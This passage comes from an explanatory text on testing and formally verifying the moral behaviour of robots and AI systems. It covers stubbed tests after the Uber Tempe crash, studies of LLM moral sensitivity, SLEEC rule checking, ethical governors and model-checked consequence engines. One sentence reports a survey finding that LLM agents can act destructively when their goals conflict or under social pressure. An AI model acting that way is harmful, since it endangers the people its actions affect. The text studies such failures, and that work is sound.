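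The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it did not account for people crossing there and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and so discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road.

A stubbed test for this car might supply the report that a pedestrian is crossing from the left and will soon be in the car's lane, with slowing down as the expected answer. A very simple rule would pass this test, but a car with that rule could still have hit her, because the rule would never have received the report.

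Welsh told Bartneck that the flip-flopping was a classification problem and not a moral one. This is right about most of those five seconds, but not about the last 1.2. By then the software had correctly placed her directly ahead, but it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. After that second, the hardest braking that the design allowed could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation the car would only sound an alert and begin to slow gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact, because the designers relied on the human operator to handle emergencies.

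A stubbed test could have exposed that decision. The stub would report a person directly ahead, too close for the car to stop, and the software would have failed because the expected response would be to brake as hard as possible anyway. Stubbed tests would still have missed the sensing fault, which is a good reason to use them alongside tests of the whole car.

Uber later removed the delay, allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. When Uber replayed the sensor data, the new software recognised the woman from about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

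Welsh conceded later in the interview that deciding whether something is a human or a balloon can become a moral matter if the car is about to hit it.

### Recording what each stub promises

A stub makes an implicit promise about the component that will replace it. If a developer writes the promise down, somebody can test the real component against it later. For a car like the one in Tempe, the record might look like this:

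| The stub reports | What it promises | How to test the real component |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is crossing ahead | The sensors will report anyone on the road within 80 metres, day or night, at a crosswalk or not | Replay recordings of people crossing in many places, some of them pushing bicycles or prams |
| The pedestrian is moving left to right | The direction will stay correct if the classification changes | Force a change of classification halfway through a recording and check the direction |
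| Nothing else | Nothing else on the road should change the decision | Ask experienced drivers to list what matters on the same recordings, and compare |

Writing the promise can reveal a fault before anyone runs the test. An engineer who has to write "at a crosswalk or not" will probably notice that the design doesn't account for people who cross elsewhere.

Programmers call such checks *contract tests*. *Contract Test* (2011), an article on martinfowler.com, recommends running them separately from the ordinary tests, whenever the outside service is likely to have changed. Once a day is often enough. A failure need not stop everyone's work, but someone should then make the stub and the service agree again.

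Moral stubs need stricter treatment in two respects. An ordinary contract test may check only the format of a reply, since the data change from day to day. A moral one also has to check whether the reply is true, because a classifier that reports "vehicle" for a woman with a bicycle still returns a valid format. And because no classifier is always right, the contract should include an error rate, the conditions in which it holds, and what the reasoning should do when the report is doubtful.

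A stub can also stop matching the real component without anyone noticing. The Code Whisperer's *who tests the contract tests* calls this drifting test doubles, and warns that a programmer can change a stub and overlook a conflict with the contract tests. For example, somebody might add "the pedestrian is a child" to a stub to try out a new rule, although the car's cameras can't judge age. Every test of the rule would pass even though the rule would never apply on the road.

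Developers can also make a stub give faulty output on purpose. The stub could switch an object's label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" every half-second while the object moves steadily towards the car's lane. The expected answer would be to slow down. This tests whether the reasoning is cautious when perception is poor, and it doesn't require a working camera.

### Noticing what matters

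The last row of that table is the hardest to test because "nothing else should change the decision" is itself a moral claim. This leads to the main objection to stubbing, which is that noticing what matters is part of moral competence, and a machine given a stub doesn't have to do it.

The objection applies even to a robot with perfect cameras. It could list ten thousand true facts about a hospital room, including the colour of the walls and the position of every chair, and still have to pick out the smoke as the one that matters. Kilov and colleagues call this ability *moral sensitivity*, and complain that in most evaluations the relevant facts have already been picked out for the model. The writer of a typical test case includes only those facts, describes them with loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends with a direct question about what to do. The reader can also assume that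 every detail is relevant.

They ran two experiments to see what happens without this help. In both, language models and people read 12 short stories and answered questions about what the main character should do. Members of the public then compared pairs of answers, without being told which came from a model, on five dimensions:

- identifying the morally relevant features
- weighing their importance
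- giving reasons why they matter
- combining the reasons into a conclusion
- recognising what further information would help.

The first experiment used published stories that highlight what matters morally. In one, a technology reviewer finds a product "potentially harmful to users" and must decide whether to criticize it. 590 people judged answers from six models and from non-philosophers. No model's answers were judged significantly worse than the human answers on any dimension.

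For the second experiment, the researchers used new stories, removed loaded language and added irrelevant details. In one story, a volunteer called Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The story mentions the warm weather, a passing train and Ethan's height. It also mentions three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is not suitable for a cat, and the question is what else he should do. This time 586 people judged the answers, some of which were by professional philosophers.

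The researchers estimated a score, β, for each model, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^−β), so a β of zero means 50%. The table gives β for identifying the relevant features, with that chance in brackets.

| Model | Features highlighted | Features among irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
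| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at weighing the features in the second experiment (β of −0.34 and −0.17). None of the models differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The models were therefore weak mostly in the early steps, which a stub would have done for them.

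The differences are modest, though, and the irrelevant details may not fully explain them. The second experiment used different stories, which the models could not have seen in training, and most of its judges lived in Britain rather than North America. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best human answer to each story but used each model's first answer. The judges rated the philosophers no higher than the other people, which might mean that philosophers have no special skill at this, or have one that the judges could not detect.

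Applying Kilov and colleagues' result to stubs is an inference, because they did not study stubs. It assumes that a story that highlights what matters resembles a stub's report, and that a cluttered story is closer to what a robot has to work with. If a machine can do well on the first kind of story and badly on the second, passing stubbed tests is weak evidence that it would notice the smoke. Even the cluttered stories were easier than a real room, because a person had already turned the scene into a few paragraphs of text.

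### What later models do

Kilov and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, but its newest model dates from early 2025. Later results are mixed, and the better models look more sensitive.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, irrelevant stories before moral questions. Some were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell, and others were neutral. In cases with a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose that action than when it saw no story. But compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all. Three of the four models in the main tests were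 small, which may make them easier to distract, and the fourth was GPT-4.1.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They generated 1,000 cases and compared answers to the same case with and without clutter (Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories), which is a cleaner design than using different stories. Each model listed the morally relevant features, and software measured how similar in meaning the lists were. The clutter often changed the number of features listed, but average similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much weaker model fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

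The average score can still be high when a model misses the one feature that matters. Suppose that a model is scored on ten features of Ethan's visit and, because of the clutter, omits the hungry children. If the other nine features score 0.86 and the missing one scores 0.60, the average is still 0.83. The researchers also favoured cases that scored highly on a dictionary of moral vocabulary, so the wording probably still signalled what mattered. They acknowledge that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time, and that analysing a text well does not show that a model would act well.

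In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, another optimistic study, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write marking schemes for moral dilemmas and compared them with schemes by philosophers. Schemes from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. When the same models discussed the dilemmas, they scored 68% to 72%, so they can evidently list more considerations than they raise in discussion. But schemes from Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, also covered 81%, which suggests that a model can score well by listing many standard considerations.

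All these feature-listing studies have a further problem, because asking a model what is morally relevant implies that something is. A ward robot entering a room to deliver a pill gets no such hint. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with good scores on moral judgement can still act destructively as agents when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure.

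Developers could design stubs that leave the program to pick out more of the relevant facts itself. Instead of reporting "the patient is asleep and there is smoke", a stub could return forty true readings from the room, with the smoke listed somewhere among the humidity, the bed number and the wall colour. A language model might overlook the smoke. A rule-based program like Welsh's will ignore the wall colour, because no rule mentions it, but it will also ignore the smoke if no rule mentions that. Somebody who hasn't read the rules, such as a night nurse, should therefore choose the forty readings.

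## How can moral rules be written so that a computer can check them?

A night nurse may know exactly what rule a robot needs about smoke, but she probably can't write it in formal logic, and an engineer translating it may misunderstand her. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is a small language that lets people like her write rules that a computer can check.

Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) described the language and three automatic checks for it in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*. Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tried the language out with experts in a journal article of the same title. The lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists who helped design the language preferred "when", "then" and "unless" to the "if-then-else" of ordinary programming, mainly because those words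 made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

### Building a rule for a drone

The main example is a firefighting drone. It uses a thermal camera to look for a fire at a warehouse, reports the location to a human operator, and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Its camera may film bystanders, and its alarm is unpleasant at close range.

Before writing rules, the rule writer lists what the drone can do and detect. *Events*, such as `CameraStart`, `SoundAlarm` and `GoHome`, happen at a particular moment. *Measures* are values the drone can look up at any time, such as the temperature, whether a person is nearby, or whether the wind is light, moderate or strong. Rules can use only what is on the list, so nobody can write a rule about smoke for a drone that can't detect it.

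The simplest version of the rule warns people that the drone is filming:

`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm`

But it is antisocial to sound a loud alarm right next to somebody, so the author adds a *defeater*, a condition under which the rule lapses or a different response replaces the usual one:

`unless personNearby then GoHome`

A high temperature suggests a fire, and finding a fire matters more than a bystander's privacy. So the author adds another defeater:

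`unless temperature > 35`

This one has no response attached. When it is true, the rule lapses, and the drone may film without sounding the alarm or leaving. If several defeaters are true at once, the last one wins, which gives four cases:

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | What the drone must do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |

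Whoever writes the rule still has to choose a suitable temperature threshold. July afternoons in Seville often reach 35 degrees without a fire, so a 35-degree threshold would not protect people's privacy then.

Rules can also have time limits. `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds` sets a deadline, and adding `otherwise GoHome` requires the drone to go home if it misses that deadline, perhaps because its loudspeaker is broken. In a prohibition, the time limit sets how long the ban lasts, so `not GoHome within 5 minutes` means that the drone must not go home for the next five minutes.

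Every prohibition needs a time limit, because otherwise a single alarm would stop the drone from ever going home again. The experts who tried the language ran into this restriction, which rules out a direct translation of rules such as "never hide a pill in a patient's food". They also had to replace vague phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact numbers.

### Checking for conflicts

The SLEEC tool translates each rule into *tock-CSP*, a mathematical notation for processes that run side by side. The resulting process waits for the rule's trigger, reads the measures it needs, allows only behaviour that satisfies the rule, and then goes back to waiting. An event called a *tock* marks each second. A run of the drone is a list of events and tocks, called a *trace*, and the meaning of a rule is the set of traces it allows. An existing model checker, FDR, compares these sets.

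Suppose that one author wants the drone to save its battery, and another wants to protect the people at its base from a drone that arrives with its alarm blaring. They write:

- `when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minutes`
- `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`

Each rule is sensible by itself. To find out whether they conflict, the model checker runs them together and searches for a point at which nothing more can happen. It finds this trace:

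| Time | Event | What the rules now require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The battery becomes critical at 20 °C | Go home by 60 seconds |
| 13 seconds | The alarm sounds | Stay away from home until 313 seconds |
| 60 seconds | Another 47 seconds have passed | Go home now, and stay away |

A drone that set off for home in the first 12 seconds would have obeyed both rules. The checker still reports a conflict because it flags any two rules that can lead to a situation where the drone must break one of them, even if acting differently earlier would have prevented it. This is reasonable, since the drone can't always avoid such a situation. If the alarm sounds first and the battery becomes critical a minute later, the drone must be on its way home by the end of the second minute but is not allowed to leave until the end of the fifth.

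Rules without deadlines can also block each other. In another example, the battery is critical, a person is nearby and the temperature is 33 degrees. One rule requires the drone to go home, and another requires it to sound the alarm. In ordinary English, the drone could do one and then the other. But in the formal version, each rule forbids the other's action until its own has been done, so the drone can only let time pass. A separate check catches this kind of conflict. The check is useful because someone who reads only the English might miss the problem, but the example also shows that a formal rule can be stricter than its author intended.

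### Checking for redundancy and compliance

A rule is redundant if another rule already guarantees everything it requires. Yaman and colleagues give the example of a rule that the drone must sound its alarm if it starts filming with a person nearby, and a stricter rule that it must do so within two seconds. Every trace that the strict rule allows is also allowed by the loose one:

traces(strict) ⊆ traces(loose)

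The author can delete the loose rule without changing what the drone may do.

These rules are meant to warn a nearby person about the camera, whereas the policy built above sends the drone away to spare the person's ears. The language can express these opposite policies equally well.

To check compliance, developers need a model of the drone's own program. They can draw it in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software, and other tools convert the diagram into tock-CSP. The program complies if every trace it can produce is one that the rule allows, ignoring events that the rule doesn't mention. The drone's design passed the two-second rule but broke the rule about staying away from home. The model checker gave this run as evidence:

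1. The wind is light and the temperature is 36 degrees, so the drone starts its camera.
2. A person is nearby and the battery is not sufficiently charged. The drone sounds its alarm.
3. One second passes.
4. The battery becomes critical, and the drone goes home.

It has left 4 minutes and 59 seconds too early.

The experts later changed the rule so that the drone has to stay away only if its battery is charged when the alarm sounds, and the same design then passed. This change was probably right, since a drone that obeyed the old rule might have crashed. But it means that a program can go from breaking the rules to following them without being changed itself, and Yaman and colleagues were right to send such results back to people.

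### Five experts and a dressing robot

The other case study is a robot that helps a physically impaired person put on a coat or gown at home. It also watches for falls, can call a support team, and opens and closes the curtains.

Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts to write rules for both machines. Their fields were psychology and ethics; law and ethics; ethics; moral psychology and law; and engineering. The experts first worked alone, then had sessions where they could negotiate. The researchers added a few rules of their own and ran the checks.

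| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |
| Rules relevant to the design | 2 | 5 |
| Relevant rules that the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that all the reported conflicts and redundancies were real. However, the robot's three conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's abilities. They resolved each conflict by deleting a rule. Because they disagreed about vocabulary rather than about how to treat a person who needs help with a coat, finding these conflicts is useful but is weak evidence that the method helps people with serious moral disagreements.

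The compliance checks also covered few rules, because the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine abilities that the machines did not have. The robot failed because one rule could conflict with its design. The rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt if dressing fails, and the robot may call support only after that. But an engineer had also designed the robot to call support within one minute of a fall, if the user agreed. The model checker found a run in which the user falls, agrees to a call, and then dressing fails, so the robot has to call within one minute but also has to wait two. The model checker can set measurements freely, and the bedroom in this run is at minus two degrees.

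A domain expert decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so the repair was to relax it. This makes the design consistent with the rule, but somebody who has fallen may now wait longer for help because of a delay meant for discussing their coat. The 2023 version of the paper suggests a better repair, which is to treat a call about a fall and a call about dressing as separate events, so that the delay applies only to the dressing call.

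Checking the robot's 21 rules for conflict and redundancy took less than 40 minutes on a large server. The tool compared only the 49 pairs that shared an event. Long time limits are a bigger problem, because the model advances second by second. When the researchers made every deadline eight times longer, the redundancy check on all 21 rules did not finish within six hours.

### What does "unless" mean?

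Defeaters make rules easier to write, but they are easy to get wrong. In the 2023 version of the dressing robot's rules, the robot must call support when the user falls, unless the user does not agree. The 2025 version adds `unless emergency`. Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's agreement only when there is no emergency.

Under the language's definition, though, the new rule means something else. The last true defeater takes effect, and this one has no response, so the rule lapses in an emergency. The robot then has no duty to call anyone, even if the user begs for help. The clause should have been `unless emergency then SupportCalled`.

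The experts' rule about curtains avoids this mistake because its final defeater restates the response the robot should give. The robot must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is underdressed. It then refuses, unless the user is very distressed, in which case it opens them.

None of the three checks is designed to catch the error in the emergency rule. A rule that requires nothing can't clash with much, and a robot that does nothing complies with it. To find the error, somebody has to read the rule or test it on a case in which the user has fallen and needs an ambulance.

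Translating "unless" into ordinary logic causes more trouble. Some earlier work treated it as "or", so that "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" became "the curtains are open or the user is undressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that this fails for a chain of defeaters. Adding "or the user is highly distressed" makes the whole statement true whenever the user is highly distressed, even if the curtains stay shut.

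Researchers also seem to disagree about how a chain of defeaters works. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a robot that guides diabetes patients through exercises. If a patient stops, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

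De Sanctis and colleagues say that the check for physical problems applies only after the robot has encouraged the patient. In Yaman and colleagues' version of the language, the last true defeater wins whether or not the earlier ones are true, so the robot would alert the nurse at once. De Sanctis and colleagues add that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe problems. Even so, if a patient has a pulled muscle, what looks like the same rule could lead the robot to alert a nurse under one reading and encourage the patient under the other.

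### Deciding which rule should give way

The conflict check identifies two rules that clash, but it does not know which one matters more. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, show how a team might repair such a clash. Their robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. It has these rules, among others:

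- If the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- If a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

If the person falls and tells the robot not to call, the robot must not call for four minutes. If the pasta catches fire a minute later, the robot must call within two minutes, but the ban lasts another three. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban from four minutes to one.

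The repair removes the clash, because the ban now always ends in time for the fire call. But it also shortens the ban when there is no fire. Somebody who falls, feels fine and refuses help used to have four minutes in which the robot could not overrule them, and now has one. A defeater that lifted the ban when there was smoke would have removed the clash and kept the four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues describe a working robot in which the smoke alarm overrides the ban, but their repaired rules do not contain that priority.

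The same rules have a worse problem, which the conflict check does not test for. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rules forbid the robot from calling for help when the person most needs it. The tool LEGOS-SLEEC can find this problem because it also takes a list of things the robot must remain able to do, and reports when the rules make one of them impossible. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

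The tool can also check the rules against a list of outcomes to prevent and report any that the rules allow. This check might have caught the dressing robot's faulty emergency rule if somebody had listed "the user falls in an emergency and the robot calls nobody". It depends on people thinking of the right outcomes, much as test-first development depends on them thinking of the right tests.

Some conflicts between rules appear only when circumstances change. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that tracks a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the system switches to a new consent setting during a walk, one rule requires it to stop tracking and another requires it to continue. The tool identifies both rules, and the team can trace them back to the human values they came from. This helps people understand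 the choice, which they still have to make themselves.

Calinescu and colleagues think that some disagreements may have no acceptable repair, and that the team should then cancel the robot. They count this as a good outcome. The option is useful, but a company that has already paid for the robot may be reluctant to take it.

### Measuring distress

Under the curtain rule, the agent opens the curtains for an underdressed user only if the user's distress is above "medium". A computer can check this rule because the language treats distress as a measure with a few ordered levels. Someone still has to design a way to measure distress. Yaman and colleagues suggest inferring it from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice, but heart rate can also rise for other reasons, such as climbing stairs.

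The checks don't test whether the robot's measure of distress is accurate. If the robot mistakes exertion for distress, it may open the curtains and expose a half-dressed person to the neighbours while complying fully with its rules. The person who writes the rule and the engineer who builds the measure also have to mean the same thing by "medium", and the tool can't check that they do.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* handles vague terms like "distressed" with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A user could be distressed to degree 0.6, for example, which fits the meaning of the word better than a simple yes or no. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them shut, so somebody has to decide what degree of distress outweighs a given degree of undress.

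### Using language models to write and repair rules

Yaman and colleagues' five experts found the language intuitive, but *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a trial in which eight people, including a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist and two engineers, found writing rules difficult and slow. This was partly because an early version of the tool did not catch simple mistakes, such as forgetting to define an event, and they often had to guess what was wrong.

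The model checker's output is also hard to read. It is a trace of events and tocks, in which a lawyer may not recognise a moral conflict. Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, use a language model to explain these traces in plain English. This is a fairly safe use of a language model. A bad explanation might lead somebody to a poor repair, but the model checker has already established that the conflict exists and can check the repaired rules.

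*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses the language model earlier in the process. SLEEC treats events and measures as independent unless someone specifies how they are related, so it would allow the drone's battery to be charged and critical at once. It also treats two experts' different names for the same action as separate actions. The language model uses descriptions of the robot's abilities to suggest relations, for example that two events are the same or that one always involves the other.

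This could have prevented the naming problems in the dressing robot's rules. But mistakes matter more here, because the suggestions affect which situations the checker examines. If the language model wrongly labels two conditions as unable to occur together, the checker may skip the situation in which the rules clash. A person who knows the robot should review the suggestions before anyone relies on them.

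### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues turned their nine rules for the exercise robot into an ethical governor. It monitors the robot's situation, identifies which rule applies, and directs the robot's actions.

The team generated 750 situations at random, and in every one the governor gave the instructions that the rules called for. It took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, which is fast enough for a robot that counts a person's sit-ups. In further tests with much larger sets of rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

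The governor's perfect score shows only that the team translated the rules correctly into code, because the expected answers came from those same rules. The tests did not measure whether the rules are good or, because they used simulated sensor readings, whether the robot would notice a patient in pain. The team asked four experts to review the rules, but all four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC themselves. A diabetes nurse or a patient might have raised different objections.

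The team also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which responded correctly. The prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it can't enforce the rule's one-minute rest for patients between exercises.

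## What does a proof add to a set of passed tests?

The governor for the exercise robot gave the right instruction in all 750 situations that its developers tried, but it could still give a wrong one in the next. Tests only sample the situations a machine might meet. A proof can cover every situation that a model of the machine can represent, which is a much larger set but still doesn't include everything that could happen in the real world.

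### How much do the tests cover?

Programmers measure how thorough their tests are by *coverage*, which in its simplest form is the share of lines of code that at least one test runs. This measure can hide a serious gap, because a test can only run code that exists. If nobody wrote code to handle smoke, the tests can run every line of the ward robot's program even though none of them involves smoke.

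In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) propose that testers also measure how many kinds of situation a robot has met. They imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up, fails to recognise the snow on the grass, and slides towards a group of children with a sledge. If neither the code nor the written requirements mention snow, tests could cover all the code and every requirement and still miss this hazard.

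To measure situation coverage, testers list elements such as weather, terrain and other road users, then count how many elements, or combinations of elements, their tests include. Counting only individual elements can miss important combinations. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a hospital room, including whether the patient is awake and whether there is smoke. Two tests, one with all ten facts true and the other with all ten false, include both values of every fact, but neither has a sleeping patient in a smoky room. Six well-chosen tests can include every pair of values for any two facts, while covering every combination of all ten facts takes 1,024 tests.

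Any such scheme depends on what Alexander and colleagues call a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that the robot will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, in situations the testers treat as equivalent. For example, testers who put afternoon naps and a night's sleep in one category might never catch a robot that keeps quiet only because of a night-time timer. Testers can partly check the hypothesis by planting faults in the robot and counting how many the tests find. Even so, Alexander and colleagues accept that testing alone can't support a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, about fourteen months of continuous use.

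### Do moral cases generalise?

Moral tests need a second assumption, that the same response is *right* in both situations. *Moral particularists* such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy challenge this. They argue that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In Dancy's example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from the library. On the ward, the robot normally has a reason to do something if a patient would enjoy it. But if he would enjoy hearing about his neighbour's embarrassing diagnosis, his enjoyment arguably makes telling him worse. So even if the robot rightly pleased a patient in a hundred tests, we may not be able to infer what it should do in the next case.

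Generalists reply that these examples describe the features too crudely. Perhaps the reason to return the book was always that it belonged to the lender. That reason never counts against returning it, and is absent when the book is stolen. Ross's basic duties work like this, since harming someone always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. A generalist can also write the exception into the rule, as SLEEC's "unless" clauses do.

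A machine that gives reminders and raises alarms needs far fewer exceptions than a person does. Particularists will answer that the list of exceptions never ends, which may be true of a whole human life but seems too general an objection to rule out testing. Testers can also look for reversals by putting the same feature into many different cases. The objection is still a good reason to keep the machine's job narrow.

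A proof covers every case in the model, so it can replace the assumption that the machine behaves uniformly. We still have to assume that the rule the machine provably follows is morally right, because somebody has to write that rule, and it may be wrong in a case nobody considered.

### Model-checking the consequence engine

Winfield's consequence engine simulates a robot's possible actions and picks one by fixed rules that put human safety first. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt it as an agent program, in which a model checker can inspect what the robot "believes". The new engine selects the actions with the least bad predicted outcomes for humans, then narrows those to the ones least bad for the robot.

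A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the team replaced the arena with a grid of five squares by five, with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each of two simulated humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The team tried to prove three properties:

- **The robot always reaches its target.** The checker confirmed this.
- **No human ever falls into the hole.** This is false. In some states the hole lies between the robot and the second human, so the robot can't reach her without falling in.
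- **If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, she never falls in.** The checker confirmed this for each human.

The third result is surprising, because the robot should be able to save only one person if both step towards the hole together. The result holds because the robot's first move always takes it to the same far corner. Whenever both humans are in danger, the hole blocks the robot's way to the second, so the promise doesn't apply to her. A second tool, which calculates probabilities, showed that the first human never falls in and the second falls in 71.875% of the time.

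The robot's first move puts it where it can't reach the person who needs rescuing, and the engine can't predict this because it evaluates one action at a time. Anyone who read only the proved property would probably expect the robot to do much better, because the property sounds like a guarantee that it will rescue anyone it can.

The model also omits the real robot's tendency to dither between two people in danger. In the grid, the robot can move to any square in one step, so it cannot change direction on the way.

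Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by checking the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. The checker covered all 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible sets of predictions. The engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when every other action was predicted to do the same. It selected an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only when every alternative was predicted to put the robot or a human in the hole, or to cause a human to collide with something.

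This proves that the engine has the intended priorities wherever the robot is, but not that its predictions are accurate. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues make the same distinction in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* about a later version, which they ran on humanoid robots with Asimov's laws as the test rules. They write that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but one can show that it acts "for the right reasons".

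Passed tests show what a machine did, while a proof about its decision rule can show which considerations its choices depend on. This is probably the most valuable thing a proof adds, because acting for the right reasons is close to the definition of moral competence. The machine's "reasons" are still only the predictions and priorities that its designers wrote into the program.

### Proving what a moral code guarantees

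A theorem prover, unlike a model checker, starts from statements written in logic and derives what follows from them. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible under a code chosen by people. If the prover can't settle a case, the robot stops and consults a human. This is sensible before turning off a ventilator, but less so before raising a fire alarm, where the delay could endanger people.

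In their example, two robots work overnight in an intensive-care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support, and could switch it off to provide organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. The best outcome is that neither robot does this. The team compared four codes:

| Code | Life support | Painkiller | Does it guarantee the best outcome? |
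|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must switch off | No rule | No |
| J* | Must switch off | Must delay | No |
| O | No rule | Must not delay | No |
| O* | Must not switch off | Must not delay | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. The code obliges the first robot to leave the life support on and the second not to delay the painkiller. The team assumes that the robots meet their obligations, so both patients get their treatment, which is the outcome defined as best.

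Code O has no rule about life support, so a robot under this code might leave the machine on in every test. The prover still can't derive the best outcome, because nothing in the code requires it. A failed proof attempt can therefore reveal a gap in the code even when the robot passes every test.

The example is tiny, though, and it assumes that robots do what they ought to do, which is much of what an engineer would want to check. Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge a problem in reasoning about people who fail in their duties. Suppose a surgeon ought to operate, and ought to tell the patient if he is going to. If he isn't going to operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is. He doesn't operate. Standard deontic logic then implies both that he ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, which is a contradiction. People in hospitals often fail in their duties, so a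 robot there needs a logic that can handle such cases.

### Checking fuzzy rules about a refused pill

Dyoub and Lisi apply formal checks to the ward robot's problem of a competent patient who refuses her medicine. Their method bases the decision on the risk of physical harm to her. The robot receives two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe her illness is and one for her mental condition. Fuzzy rules then combine the two into a level of risk, and the risk determines the action:

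| Severity of illness | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept refusal | Accept refusal | Accept refusal |
| Medium | Accept refusal | Try again later | Try again now |
| High | Try again later | Try again now | Try again now |

Dyoub and Lisi verify the rules by converting them into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move from one statement to the next as rules apply. They trace every path through it to look for missing links, contradictions, loops and redundant rules, and find none.

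The rules did less well in validation, when they were compared with a reference model that had been discussed with experts in the field. That model included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The original rules left these out, and the structural checks couldn't have found the omission. As a result, the rules would accept a refusal that was harmless that day but dangerous over a year.

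After adding the missing factor, they ran two numerical tests. Each rule has a certainty between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies this by the truth of the rule's weakest condition. In the first test, "the illness is severe" was true to degree 0.9 and "her mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8. The rule's certainty was 0.9, so "the risk is high" came out at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the required 0.70. In the second test, "try again later" should also have exceeded 0.70, but they calculated only 0.64.

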